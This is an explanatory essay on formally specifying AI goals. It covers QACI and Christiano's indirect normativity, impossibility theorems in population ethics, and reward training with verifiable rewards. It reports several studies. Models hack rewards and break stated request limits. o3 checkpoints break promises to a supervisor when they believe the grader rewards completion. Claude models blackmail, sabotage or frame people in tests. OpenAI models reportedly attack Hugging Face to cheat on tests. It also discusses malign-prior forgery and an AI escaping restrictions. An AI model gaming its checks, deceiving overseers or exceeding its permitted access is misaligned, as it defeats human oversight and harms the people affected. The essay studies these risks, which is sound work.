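The earlier post on locating data distinguishes between naive and adversarial mistakes. In a naive mistake, the programs find something irrelevant and the replacement produces nonsense. Leake hopes that nonsensical replies will favour no particular action, so that a modest weight on the right locations will decide the result. Rescaling the replies makes this harder, because a bad location counts in full even if its reply is barely detectable.

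An adversarial mistake occurs when someone arranges for the formula to find their file. An AI could, for example, fill most of the space it controls with fake questions and replies. Two defences against this are looking for the earliest match and requiring the question to come between the two observations. But *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, which contains an earlier version of the mathematics, acknowledges that hostile programs might control most of the weight from the start. This is the malign prior problem again, since the formula still gives more weight to simple programs in simple universes.

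Quantum branches make forgery easier than the 2^(−623) calculation suggests. If Alice's computer draws n random bits from a quantum source, her particular file appears in a fraction 2^(−n) of the branches. Alien computers that draw n random bits produce the same file in the same fraction of their branches, and the aliens can prepare a fake week to follow every possible file. They would have to forge the observations too. Leake lists whether hostile superintelligences could do this as an open problem, and hopes that a good decision theory, which the copies of Alice could work out, would reduce the danger.

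### What might happen to Alice

Any Alice who reads a sensible question can conclude that she is probably part of the AI's calculation, because random data would almost never produce such a question. One of Leake's characters worries that this discovery would drive her mad, especially when she also has unlimited computing power. Another replies that fictional people should try to influence the more real world outside, usually by cooperating with its apparent purpose, and claims to be able to do so. Christiano's simulated person would make the same discovery, and in both cases nobody can test the reaction in advance.

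The AI cannot manipulate Alice through the questions, because the designers write the first one and copies of Alice write the rest. The copies might still mislead each other, for example if a persuasive but mistaken idea spread through the notes.

Ordinary accidents also add up over a long chain. If each round has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, a chain of 5,200 rounds has only a 0.6% chance of finishing without a failure. Leake proposes arranging the copies in a network, so that later ones can notice a missing or garbled reply and continue from the others. If three copies work independently in each round, and the round succeeds when at least two of them do, the chain's chance of success rises to about 98%. This doesn't help if the copies all make the same mistake, which is likely for an error of judgement because they are the same person.

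Christiano's simulated person starts alone, but Alice can telephone colleagues because the formula follows the whole world for a week. That world may also contain people who are building dangerous AI. If someone launches a hostile superintelligence during the week, it could write the reply instead of Alice. Every round repeats the same week, so a launch that was already planned could happen in round after round. Leake lists protection against this as an unsolved problem.

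### Power given to one person

In the comments on *The formal goal is a pointer*, a critic asked how the designers could know that they had chosen someone with the right values. The critic cited Mao Zedong and the cryptocurrency executive Sam Bankman-Fried, each of whom might have had bad values, or might have had good ones and made terrible mistakes. The post's author was 60% confident that both men, and almost everyone else, would reach nearly the same values if they were rational enough. The author conceded that the problem was huge if that was wrong, but said the likely candidates were alignment researchers, who tend to be altruistic. The critic replied that people could have said the same of Bankman-Fried before his downfall.

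The critic would not trust even their own reflection with this much power, because someone given control of the universe may no longer have the values they had in ordinary society. They preferred to design a social process that most people could trust and to point the AI to it. Alice could consult such a process during her week, but the formula does not require her to.

Leake considers it an advantage that the AI adopts the values of a person in its past, whom it can no longer change. Leake argues that the danger of fixing outdated values is limited because a reasonable person would ask for people to be able to reflect and change their minds, rather than for everyone to watch the most popular television programme of 2023 forever. This protects moral progress only if Alice would ask for this freedom to reflect.

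### Acting on an uncomputable score

No computer can evaluate Score, which includes a sum over all possible universes. Leake replies that people already make reasonable guesses about such calculations. For example, anyone can guess that a boy in the room is more likely to be thinking about his father than about the Pope's uncle, even though nobody can simulate the universe from its beginning to find out. The AI could also ask people. *A rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* proposes to approximate the answer by logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them.

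The observations give the AI more information than the fingerprint of a brain scan in the objection to Christiano's definition. It can read about people and its own origins in the data that define its goal. But it still has to connect this information with an enormous abstract sum, and it might become dangerous before it can. The critic of *The formal goal is a pointer* also raised this danger. The author thought that a capable AI would probably be less overconfident than a powerful human, and suggested adapting a "Hippocratic principle" for avoiding harm, but did not say how to write it into the formula.

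Leake's own precaution is to confine the AI. Nothing in its goal protects the real world, so it would take over the world for more computing power if it could. Leake would let it output only one action, such as a command for a computer to run, and then stop. That action would most likely build a better AI to do the remaining work. A commenter objected that the first AI would have to be strongly superintelligent to do anything useful, and preferred a system whose abilities people could increase gradually.

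### After 2023

Leake had never done serious mathematics before QACI and took it on because hardly anyone else would. A commenter on Orthogonal's founding announcement regretted how little discussion the research had attracted. In April 2026, the 2023 formula was still the latest QACI mathematics listed on the forum where Leake posts as carado. In March 2026, Orthogonal's donation page still carried Leake's description of QACI as the group's "foremost agenda for the moment", but the page's text dates from the founding announcement.

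Leake's later posts discuss the malign prior. *epistemic states as a potential benign prior* describes another algorithm that gives most control to a past user's long reflection, and warns that hostile programs could still dominate its probabilities. Leake suspects that a prior not based on programs might avoid this. In the comments, Leake worried that an AI that judges its actions by the worst case, as in Kosoy's theory, might remain so uncertain that it always chose to do nothing. A commenter asked what would happen if the user supplied statements with a fundamental but unnoticed error.

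## Whether one exact number can stand for what is good

In Leake's scheme, Alice has to reply with a number between 0 and 1 for each action, and all the other formulas also produce a number. Some philosophers and AI researchers doubt that any such number could be right, even if the formula referred to the right people and a machine could calculate it. Their most precise argument comes from population ethics, which compares futures that contain different numbers of people.

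### Three populations in a circle

*In Defence of Repugnance* (Huemer, 2008) compares three worlds. A life with a welfare of 0 is neither good nor bad for the person living it, so a life at 1 is barely worth living.

| World | People and their welfare | Total welfare (millions) | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million at 100 | 100 | 100 |
| A+ | The same 1 million at 101, and 99 million more at 1 | 200 | 2 |
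| Z | The same 100 million, all at 3 | 300 | 3 |

A+ seems better than A, because the original people are slightly happier and the newcomers have lives worth living. Z seems better than A+, because it has more welfare in total and on average, and no inequality. But most people think A is better than Z, where nobody has more than a barely worthwhile life. These judgements form a cycle, like the traveller's preferences about Rome, home and the mountains, so no assignment of one number to each outcome can match all three.

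The philosopher Derek Parfit, who discovered the problem, used the name "Repugnant Conclusion" for the claim that a large enough world like Z is better than a world like A. His own argument starts with a less drastic step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* describes a version in which A+ adds only as many people as A already has, with lives somewhat less good than those of the original people. Repeating such steps eventually leads to Z.

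Any exact formula has to break the circle somewhere. Adding up everyone's welfare puts Z first. Averaging puts A first, but it has a worse consequence. Adding one person with a welfare of −100 to world A lowers the average to 99.9998, while adding a million people with a welfare of 50 lowers it to 75. A machine that maximised the average would therefore create the tormented person rather than the million happy ones. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers an AI system that maximises one of several standard welfare functions, and notes that a system maximising average welfare would have an incentive to keep the population low, possibly by killing people.

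One compromise between average and total welfare is to multiply average welfare by N^ν, where N is the number of people and ν lies between 0 (which gives the average) and 1 (which gives the total). If ν is 0.8 and we scale the result so that A scores 100, A+ scores 80 and Z scores 119, which contradicts two of the three judgements. Ku's program, which combines everyone's utility functions into one, would also have to favour some of these judgements over others if its choices affected who will exist.

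More sophisticated formulas have the same problem. In *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, Arrhenius (2000) proves that any ranking of populations that depends only on people's welfare and meets three reasonable conditions has at least one of three counterintuitive consequences. It implies the Repugnant Conclusion, it sometimes ranks adding miserable people above adding happy ones, or it sometimes ranks an unequal population above an equal one of the same size with higher average welfare. One of the conditions is that if two populations are the same size and everyone in the first is better off than everyone in the second, the first is better.

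Philosophers have tried to avoid the theorem by rejecting its background assumptions. One assumption is that "better than" is transitive, but Arrhenius shows in *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity* how to prove such theorems without it. A machine that ranks worlds by number could not give up transitivity anyway. Arrhenius's theorems also assume that a finite series of slight steps leads from a wonderful life to a barely worthwhile one. Someone who denies this can hold that no number of barely worthwhile lives outweighs a wonderful one, and so escape the original theorems. But some versions of the theorems, for choices with uncertain outcomes, do not need this assumption, and nearly all real choices have uncertain outcomes.

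### From the theorem to the machine

*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2018) concludes that systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not use a strict mathematical objective function. Its examples include medical decision aids and autonomous weapons, and it extends the warning to bureaucracies that follow rigid rules. Any exact function will conflict with a strong moral intuition in some cases. A machine that maximises the function has no reason to stop and question it when it leads to an appalling conclusion, as a doctor following a rule could.

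The theorem alone does not justify this advice. It shows that every exact ranking has a flaw, but not that an inexact ranking does better. Also, a program that allocates hospital beds may never need to compare populations of different sizes. The case for the advice therefore depends largely on the two alternatives that Eckersley proposes.

One is a partial ordering, which leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. At least two of the three pairs in the circle must be unranked, because if the system ranks A+ above A and Z above A+, transitivity puts Z above A. The system might therefore rank Z above A+ and leave A unranked against both. It then never contradicts the three judgements, but it gives no guidance on whether to turn A into Z, so someone else has to decide or the system needs a default.

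The other alternative is a probability distribution over complete rankings. Suppose the system gives a probability of 1/3 to each of these, from best to worst:

- Z, A+, A
- A, Z, A+
- A+, A, Z

Each ranking contradicts exactly one of the three judgements, so the system assigns each judgement a 1/3 chance of being wrong. No distribution can give all three a lower chance. In a circle of n judgements, every complete ranking contradicts at least one, so the chances of contradiction add up to at least 1, and at least one judgement has a chance of 1/n or more.

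The system still has to turn the distribution into a choice. If it accepts the more probable judgement on each pair, its preferences are circular again, because each of the three original judgements has a probability of 2/3. If it gives each world 2, 1 or 0 points for its place in each ranking and averages them, every world scores 1. This is again an exact utility function, and it contradicts all three judgements by treating the worlds as equally good. Picking a ranking at random avoids both results, but the choice between two worlds then depends on chance.

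Eckersley also offers, without proof, two conjectures about why uncertainty might make machines safer. The first is that powerful agents with exact, open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower other agents. The second is that agents with uncertain objectives will do so only if those other agents probably threaten a wide range of objectives.

Some recent work keeps a single objective and limits the harm it can do. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) derives rules that maximise the sum of people's utilities subject to bounds on the harm to any individual or group, and tests them on human preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot responses and trolley problems. Suppose policy X gives Alice 10 and Bob −4, while policy Y gives Alice 4 and Bob 1. X has the higher sum, 6 to 5. If Bob's expected utility may not fall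 below −1 and the system can randomise, it does best by choosing X 40% of the time, for an expected sum of 5.4. The bound protects Bob, but somebody has to set it, and the method still needs a common scale for Alice's and Bob's utilities.

### Values without a common scale

Even a single person can be unable to rank her options. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who can stay in a democracy, where she is at severe risk of poverty, or emigrate to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option without regarding them as equally good. If she did regard them as equal, an extra €100 for emigrating would decide her choice, and it does not. A utility function cannot represent this, because it assigns each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Zhi-Xuan and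 colleagues also cite experiments in which people's preferences were incomplete.

They also argue that preferences leave out most of what values mean. A preference only records that one option ranks above another, whereas concepts such as honesty, health and helpfulness both describe and evaluate. To judge whether an action was helpful, for example, we have to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action contributed to it. A machine given only someone's past rankings lacks the reasons for them, so it may extend them to new cases in ways that person would reject.

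Forcing a person to choose between options she finds incomparable can also mislead a machine about her. Companies often train chatbots on data from people who must pick the better of two answers and cannot reply that the answers are incomparable. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that such a person will look irrational, because she may pick one answer today and the other tomorrow. This matters for control because, in the paper's model, a machine always leaves the final decision to a fully rational person, but leaves it to a less rational one only if the machine represents its own uncertainty about what she wants.

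Defenders of utility functions reply that other people can exploit an agent with incomplete preferences. Suppose the woman has a place in the democracy and cannot rank the two countries, even if the democracy costs €100 more. She may swap her place for one in the secure country, since she prefers neither. For the same reason, she may then pay €100 to swap back, which leaves her with her original place and €100 less.

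The philosopher Elliott Thornley answers that she can refuse any option worse than one she has already turned down. She gave up the democracy without the charge, so she should not now accept it with the charge. Sami Petersen has turned this into a formal rule and proved that agents who follow it are safe from such schemes. The drawback is that her choice then depends on her past as well as on what is available. Johan Gustafsson, who defends the original argument, accepts the principle that a rational choice should depend only on the options ahead. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that Thornley's and Petersen's results count against the principle, and conclude that a rational agent need not maximise expected utility.

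Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see a use for machines that leave some outcomes unranked. Suppose an assistant earns 10 points for each easy request it fulfils and 2 for each hard one. If it maximises its total, it gains by persuading its user to ask for easy things. The researchers suggest that the assistant should rank outcomes only when they contain the same requests at the same times. It would still do each task as well as possible but would have no preference about which tasks it received. The researchers acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build this into large systems.

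For the special case of switching a machine off, Benavoli and colleagues instead rank options first by whether the machine obeys a shutdown instruction, and use its success at the task only to break ties. In general, no single real number can represent this ordering, because the ordering violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity condition. Under uncertainty, if one plan is even a billionth more likely than another to end in obedience, the machine must choose it, however little the plan achieves.

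A further reply is that a machine has to do something in any case. Spizzirri (2025), in *The Specification Trap*, accepts this point even though he rejects fixed utility functions. He follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin in holding that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, so there is no correct weighting to discover. But he points out that a system with a partial ordering must still select one policy when it acts. It can use a hidden weighting, choose arbitrarily, or ask a person every time, which is impractical for a system that makes millions of decisions. If it waited for an option that is better by every standard, it would nearly always leave things as they are, because almost any important action makes something worse.

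### A utility function for any behaviour

An opposite complaint is that utility functions can represent too much. The post *Conceptual problems with utility functions* (2018) starts from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Many divisions leave no way to make one player better off without hurting the other, and people use their sense of fairness to choose among them. The post concludes that values are part of how people decide, not just a function of the resulting state of the world. A commenter replied that a designer could include fairness in the utility function.

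The commenter is right if the function's input can include both an outcome and how it came about. But once the input contains the whole history, any behaviour maximises some utility function, even that of a stone lying still. We can give 1 to the sequence of actions that the agent takes and 0 to every other sequence. The traveller with circular preferences has no utility function over his three destinations, but if he pays to go round the circle forever, he perfectly maximises a function that gives 1 to doing that and 0 to everything else.

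Some defenders see this as an advantage because it lets them describe every agent in the same format. But we must know what the agent will do before we can write the function down, so the function doesn't predict the agent's behaviour or help the agent choose. If "human values are a utility function" means only that some function of this kind exists, the claim rules nothing out, because it would be equally true of a person, a stone and a random number generator.

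One has to restrict the function to make a substantive claim. Arrhenius's theorem concerns functions whose only input is people's welfare. Kosoy's score favours functions with short descriptions, so "act exactly as this program does" scores badly. One could also require that an agent be able to maximise the function in a reasonable time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a function that gives a road network a higher utility if some tour of all its towns is short enough. Even checking whether such a tour exists can take an impractical amount of computation. Christiano's definition restricts the function by naming the calculation that produces it, so nobody has to infer it from behaviour afterwards.

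Each restriction also gives the designer another way to be wrong. A designer can avoid Arrhenius's theorem by letting utility depend on who made a decision and how, but must then choose the right function from countless others of that kind.

### Goals pursued to the extreme

Maximising a function that is only approximately right can be worse than ignoring it, as the economist Charles Goodhart's law about measures that become targets suggests. Suppose the value of a life is its comfort multiplied by its freedom, so that a good life requires both. A society has 100 units of resources and spends 20 on each, which gives a value of 20 × 20 = 400. A machine that maximises only comfort first spends the 60 spare units on it, which raises the value to 80 × 20 = 1,600. It then moves the last 20 units from freedom to comfort, and the value drops to 100 × 0 = 0. Comfort increased throughout, but value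 increased with it only until the spare units ran out.

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, state an extreme form of the law: almost every goal that anyone could write down would lead to human extinction if an agent pursued it without limit. They set out a representative argument for it:

1. Every attempt to specify human values will be imperfect, because concepts such as "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to define in terms of basic physics.
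2. An agent with an imperfect goal has a reason to disrupt its environment, because it can use almost anything as a resource.
3. Enough disruption would kill everyone, since people depend on their bodies and surroundings. The agent might also kill people to stop them from objecting.
4. Restrictions will not hold a sufficiently powerful agent.

They illustrate the last step with a robot that must stay inside a chalk circle. It could persuade a person to act for it, build a second robot, rub out the chalk, or do something nobody had thought of.

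Kovarik and colleagues take no position on whether the conjecture is true. It concerns unlimited optimisation, which may be impossible in practice, and does not specify how much optimisation would be dangerous. They ask what a mathematical model would need to test the argument. The model could not simply label actions "help" and "harm", because the difficulty of defining such things is part of the argument. The agent would have to be able to take apart nearly everything in the model, including whatever restrains it, and some outcomes would have to represent human extinction. The model would also have to be simple enough for experts to find the best strategies and prove them optimal. These requirements are in tension, and a direct experiment might cause the disaster it was meant to study. Current scientific methods may therefore be unable to detect the risk, if it is real.

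The first step of the argument explicitly covers indirect specifications as well as direct ones. But an imperfect goal could still be right about extinction. For example, Hibbard's modelled people might rate extinction close to the minimum even if their other ratings were slightly off. The argument then depends on whether the things the system counts as living people would still be people after it had searched for the easiest way to satisfy them.

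van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, give up the aim of making alignment as complete as possible. They argue that full alignment is unattainable, and that even a closely aligned robot might do something intolerable. The designer of a playground cannot prevent every fall but can put soft ground under the climbing frame. In the same way, they would require the remaining risk from a robot to be limited and justified, and its assessment to be open to revision. This suits household robots, whose failures people can observe and correct, better than a system whose first serious failure might be its last.

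### Leaving the question to reflection

Christiano's definition doesn't itself rank worlds A, A+ and Z. The simulated person would have centuries to decide which of the three judgements to give up. The theorems show that nobody can keep all the judgements, but they don't rule out sensibly revising one. Huemer, for example, accepts the Repugnant Conclusion because he thinks several distorting factors influence the intuition against it, and because every theory designed to avoid it has consequences that are harder to believe. Another careful thinker might keep that intuition and give up a different one, so the final number could depend on whom the designers chose to simulate.

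The simulated person could also avoid ranking the worlds. The number has to guide the AI's actions, so they could give a high score if the AI leaves decisions about population size to the people alive at the time, and a low score if it makes those decisions itself. An exact function can therefore include a preference about who decides. The AI would then have a reason to look for easy ways to appear to leave the decisions to others, so the person would also need to define carefully what counts as leaving them to others.

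Spizzirri would still object that the definition is fixed. He argues that an AI system changes the world in ways that split the concepts its designers used. For example, consent might mean explicit approval when the designers write the goal, but users may later grow so attached to the system that they approve almost anything, and their approval no longer shows that they decided freely. A reflecting person can notice such a split if the definition lets them examine the changed world, as Christiano's does through simulation. They can then rate manipulated consent accordingly, which no fixed list of principles could do. But the people living in that world could not correct a verdict they thought was wrong, and Spizzirri holds that a specification becomes a trap when the people and events it governs can no longer change it.

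## Training current AI systems on a reward computed by a program

Nobody has built a machine that maximises Christiano's number or Leake's score. The closest current practice is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program scores a language model's answers and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The model is a neural network that writes text one piece at a time, picking each piece according to probabilities that depend on billions of numbers called weights.

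The method works wherever a program can check an answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions and games as suitable areas. For code, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a short reward program that tests the model's code. The reward is 1 if all the tests pass within three seconds and 0 otherwise. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, rewarded a model for correct final answers in a fixed format and left the reasoning to the model. During training, its accuracy on an American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

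### One update with four answers

Training looks for the weights θ that maximise

J(θ) = average of verify(q, y) − β × D(π_θ, π_ref)

Here q is a question, y is an answer that the model π_θ gives, and verify is the reward program. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which de Blanc used to compare predictions. It grows as the model differs more from a frozen reference model, π_ref, and β sets the size of the penalty for that difference.

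A popular algorithm called GRPO samples several answers to the same question and compares their rewards. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) defines the advantage of an answer with reward r as

A = (r − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct answer more probable and the wrong ones less probable.

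To see the adjustment itself, imagine a model with a single weight w, which checks its work with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). If w is −1.10, p is 0.25. Suppose the model checked only the first of its four answers. A small increase in w raises the log-probability of checking at a rate of 1 − p = 0.75, and changes the log-probability of not checking at a rate of −p = −0.25. Weighting these rates by the advantages and averaging gives

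¼ × [1.73 × 0.75 + 3 × (−0.58) × (−0.25)] = 0.43

With a step size of 0.5, w rises to −0.88 and p rises to 0.29. The penalty has no effect on the first step if the model starts identical to the reference. GRPO also limits how much one group of answers can change the model. If the limit is 20%, the correct answer stops raising p once p reaches 0.30.

When all the answers score the same, the standard deviation is zero, and *XRPO* (2025) notes that the group provides no training signal. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation also gives more weight to questions whose rewards vary little. A single success among 16 answers has an advantage of 3.87, compared with 1 for each success when half the answers succeed. This helps a model learn from a rare correct solution, but it gives the same extra weight to a rare trick that fools the tests.

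### What the reward leaves in the network

After the update, the toy model consists of the number −0.88 and contains neither the reward program nor any instruction to seek reward. A real network is far more complicated, but its reward program is also separate software, which the developer can delete when training ends. Hibbard's agents evaluate their utility function at every decision, whereas in reinforcement learning of this kind the training algorithm maximises the reward and the network keeps the resulting weights.

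Many different networks could earn the same rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a game-playing agent whose designers rewarded it for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right. A model can also earn high rewards without representing reward at all. A companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives the example of a model that has learned to add a command that skips difficult tests. The delusion box arguments are about agents that choose actions by calculating expected reward, so they apply to a trained network only if training produces such an agent.

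Training can push a network in that direction. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. They further trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader (the process that scores the model) rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty, while the leadership wants the task finished by any means. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, although it could not complete its task without it.

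The late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned from the documents that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. The size of the trend varied between tests, and the figures do not describe the behaviour of the released o3 model, which also had safety training. But they show that a model's honesty can come to depend on what it believes the grader rewards, and that such a model looks the same as an honest one while the grader rewards honesty.

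### When breaking the rules pays

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* considers it an advantage to replace a learned, fallible judge of answers with a fixed program, except that an answer may pass the program's check without being correct. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes an experiment that deliberately creates this situation. A model writing code earns 3 points if its solution passes the real tests or if its own test function runs without an error, plus half a point for code that compiles. The objective J therefore rewards an empty test function as much as a real solution.

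Reward hacking usually means exploiting such an error in the measurement. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) shows that a model can also learn to break rules when the reward measures useful work accurately. In one task, a model completes computing jobs and may send a limited number of requests to an outside service. The instructions state the limit, but the software does not enforce it, so extra requests produce more real work and a higher reward. Shen trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO. In some runs, the best rule-breaking strategy beat every permitted one in only a quarter of the training tasks. After 128 updates, 97.9% of the model's attempts on new tasks of this type still broke the limit and earned a higher reward than any permitted strategy could.

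A simple remedy is to subtract 1 from the reward whenever the model breaks a rule. In theory, the penalty has to exceed the difference between the highest reward the model can get by breaking the rules and the highest it can get by following them. If these are 1.0 and 0.7, any penalty above 0.3 makes following the rules the better strategy. The table shows the results of another comparison by Shen, with 48 attempts behind each number.

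| Result | Before training | Trained on task reward | Trained with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke the limit for a higher reward than any permitted strategy | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Completed the task within the rules | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Work done under the limit (1 = all of it) | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Work done with permission for more requests | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

An evaluation that measured only the work done would have ranked the rule-breaking model first. The penalty also helped on unfamiliar tasks, in which the model had to obtain new evidence or approval when the rules changed. The model trained with the penalty completed 89.1% of these tasks within the rules, compared with 53.1% for the one trained without it. But Shen built each environment so that a program could detect every violation. To do the same for everything people care about, a developer would already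 need most of the utility function.

### Whether reward hacking spreads

Anthropic reported in 2025 that models that learned to hack their rewards in coding tasks also behaved badly in unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom tried to reproduce this result at the UK AI Security Institute with four openly available models (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, 2026). The models solved programming-contest problems in an environment with three deliberate loopholes. In one version, the prompt described the loopholes and told the model not to use them, but all four models learned to use them under most training settings. In the other version, the prompt did not mention the loopholes, but the models had first trained on about 70,000 invented documents about them, and two of the four learned to hack.

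The spread to other behaviour was much less consistent. In a test of how often a model would frame a colleague after the second version of the experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model did so 65% of the time in one run and 39% in another that differed only in its random seed. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the figures were 25% and 15%. Rates on most of the other tests were below 10%. The smaller model's result is also hard to interpret, because a control model trained without loopholes drifted slightly towards misbehaviour too. The experiment supports the claim that reward hacking can spread to other misbehaviour, but a developer could not predict the extent of the spread from the hacking alone.

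*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero 2026), a review published by MIRI, finds that more capable models hack in more sophisticated ways, but that the evidence is mixed on whether they hack more often. Telling a model not to hack may not help much. The review cites a 2025 test by the evaluation group METR in which the rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original prompt and 70% with the added sentence "Please do not reward hack."

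*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) concludes from work on coding agents that no fixed reward function stays effective as the model becomes more capable, so developers must keep improving the checks. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to specify a goal once and never revise it. Christiano's definition partly addresses the problem, because the simulated person can think about how an AI might cheat before choosing a number. But this doesn't help in training, because GRPO needs a reward for every answer it samples, and no computer could finish the calculation that produces Christiano's number. A developer could instead use a real person's rating after an hour's thought, but the model would then learn to produce answers that people rate highly after an hour, with the usual problems of Goodhart's law.

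### Orthogonal's two-part plan

Orthogonal, the nonprofit behind QACI, wants to avoid training a network and then trying to correct its goals. Leake expects further progress with current methods to produce a powerful agent whose goal nobody chose. Orthogonal instead plans to write a formula that would be safe to maximise, for which QACI is its best candidate, and to design an AI that takes a formula as input and chooses actions that score highly by it.

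Under the plan, the formula should lead to desirable actions if a machine with unlimited computing power maximised it, and the AI should approximate those actions well enough with limited power. Leake wants a goal that is right for any AI above some level of ability, because most training methods instead produce a system that behaves well up to some level and may then fail. The designers would have to make sure the AI was already above the required level when they started it.

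Programs that take a formula as input exist for narrow problems. A route planner can minimise time, distance or tolls, depending on which cost function its user supplies, because it has a complete map and a reliable way to search it. AIXI with a general utility function extends this idea to every environment, but no computer can run it. Nobody knows how to build a program of this kind that can run and is highly capable in the world at large. Pasting the formula into a language model's prompt would make it an input, but whether the model pursued it would depend on the behaviour it had learned in training.

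Critics of the plan doubted that Orthogonal could build the second part in time, and one doubted that a generally capable system could work as a strong agent with a single coherent goal. Leake largely accepts the concern about time and thinks the plan might succeed in fewer than one in ten possible futures, but expects it to account for most of the futures in which any plan succeeds. If Orthogonal found a suitable design, it might ask the large AI companies to help build it, and current AI systems could assist with the research or serve as components. Leake's argument is a reason to work on the problem, but no one yet has a method for solving it, so no one can test how a formula such as QACI would guide a capable machine.

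Another critic argued that their own morality relies on fuzzy pattern recognition that no simple formula could capture, so they would not trust an AI to follow one. QACI relies on the judgement of the person who answers the question rather than trying to write morality as a formula, but the AI still has to work out what that person would say.

### Reasoning about a number that no computer can calculate

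In 2012, a commenter on Christiano's definition doubted that an AI with a realistic amount of computing power could do anything with such an abstract goal. AI systems have since become very good at reasoning about abstract definitions. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, with versions that a computer can check. The theorem implies that no method can compute the permanent, which is calculated from a square table of numbers, using a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the size of the table. There are infinitely many possible methods, so nobody could have proved this by testing them one by one. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) lists other results from the year, including a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computing.

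These systems can therefore establish facts about objects far too large to search through, but they may still be unable to predict what a simulated person would conclude. VP ≠ VNP has a proof short enough to write down, whereas the person's conclusion depends on the details of one brain and everything it encounters over centuries. A proof of that conclusion may not be much shorter than the simulation itself.

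An AI could act on a good probability without a proof. But careful thinkers disagree about questions such as the Repugnant Conclusion, and their verdict might depend on small differences between people or on the order in which they met the arguments. Nobody can check a prediction of what people would conclude after reflecting for a thousand years with an unlimited computer, because no records of such people exist, whereas a program can check a proof in Lean and reward a model for finding it. Developers could train a model to predict what people conclude after a week, but success at that would be weak evidence that it could predict their conclusions after a thousand years.

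Christiano worried that an AI might learn to acquire power before it could reason about its goal. Mathematical skill makes this less likely only if it carries over to predicting people. AI systems already have considerable skill at gaining access to computers. Rogero describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face and several other victims, apparently to cheat on tests OpenAI had set them.

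### Stating values in a written document

The companies that build these systems mostly describe the values they want in ordinary language. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, a 20,000-word account of Claude's values and character. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss how the company uses it in both supervised and reinforcement learning. OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec, which it reorganised in October 2026 around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation.

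A written document can easily refer to people and things because a language model has already learned from text how people use words such as "honesty" and "harm". Nobody has to locate Alice or her file in a model of physics. The developer can also revise the document, which partly answers Spizzirri's objection to fixed specifications. But the developer gives up any exact definition of what the model should do, so if two readers disagree about what care for a user requires, no calculation can settle the disagreement, even in principle.

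The document also does not become the network's goal just because the developer has written it. Like a reward program, it influences the weights through training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on invented documents that discussed a particular Model Spec, and then on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on the same examples could end up with different values, depending on which Model Spec the earlier documents had discussed. Examples of behaviour therefore do not fully determine a model's values, much as Mindermann and Armstrong argued that a person's behaviour does not reveal their values.

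*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) measured how far different kinds of training generalise. The tests placed older Claude models in fictional situations where the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests. Training it on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar situations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included the model's ethical reasons for its choice, the rate fell to about 3%.

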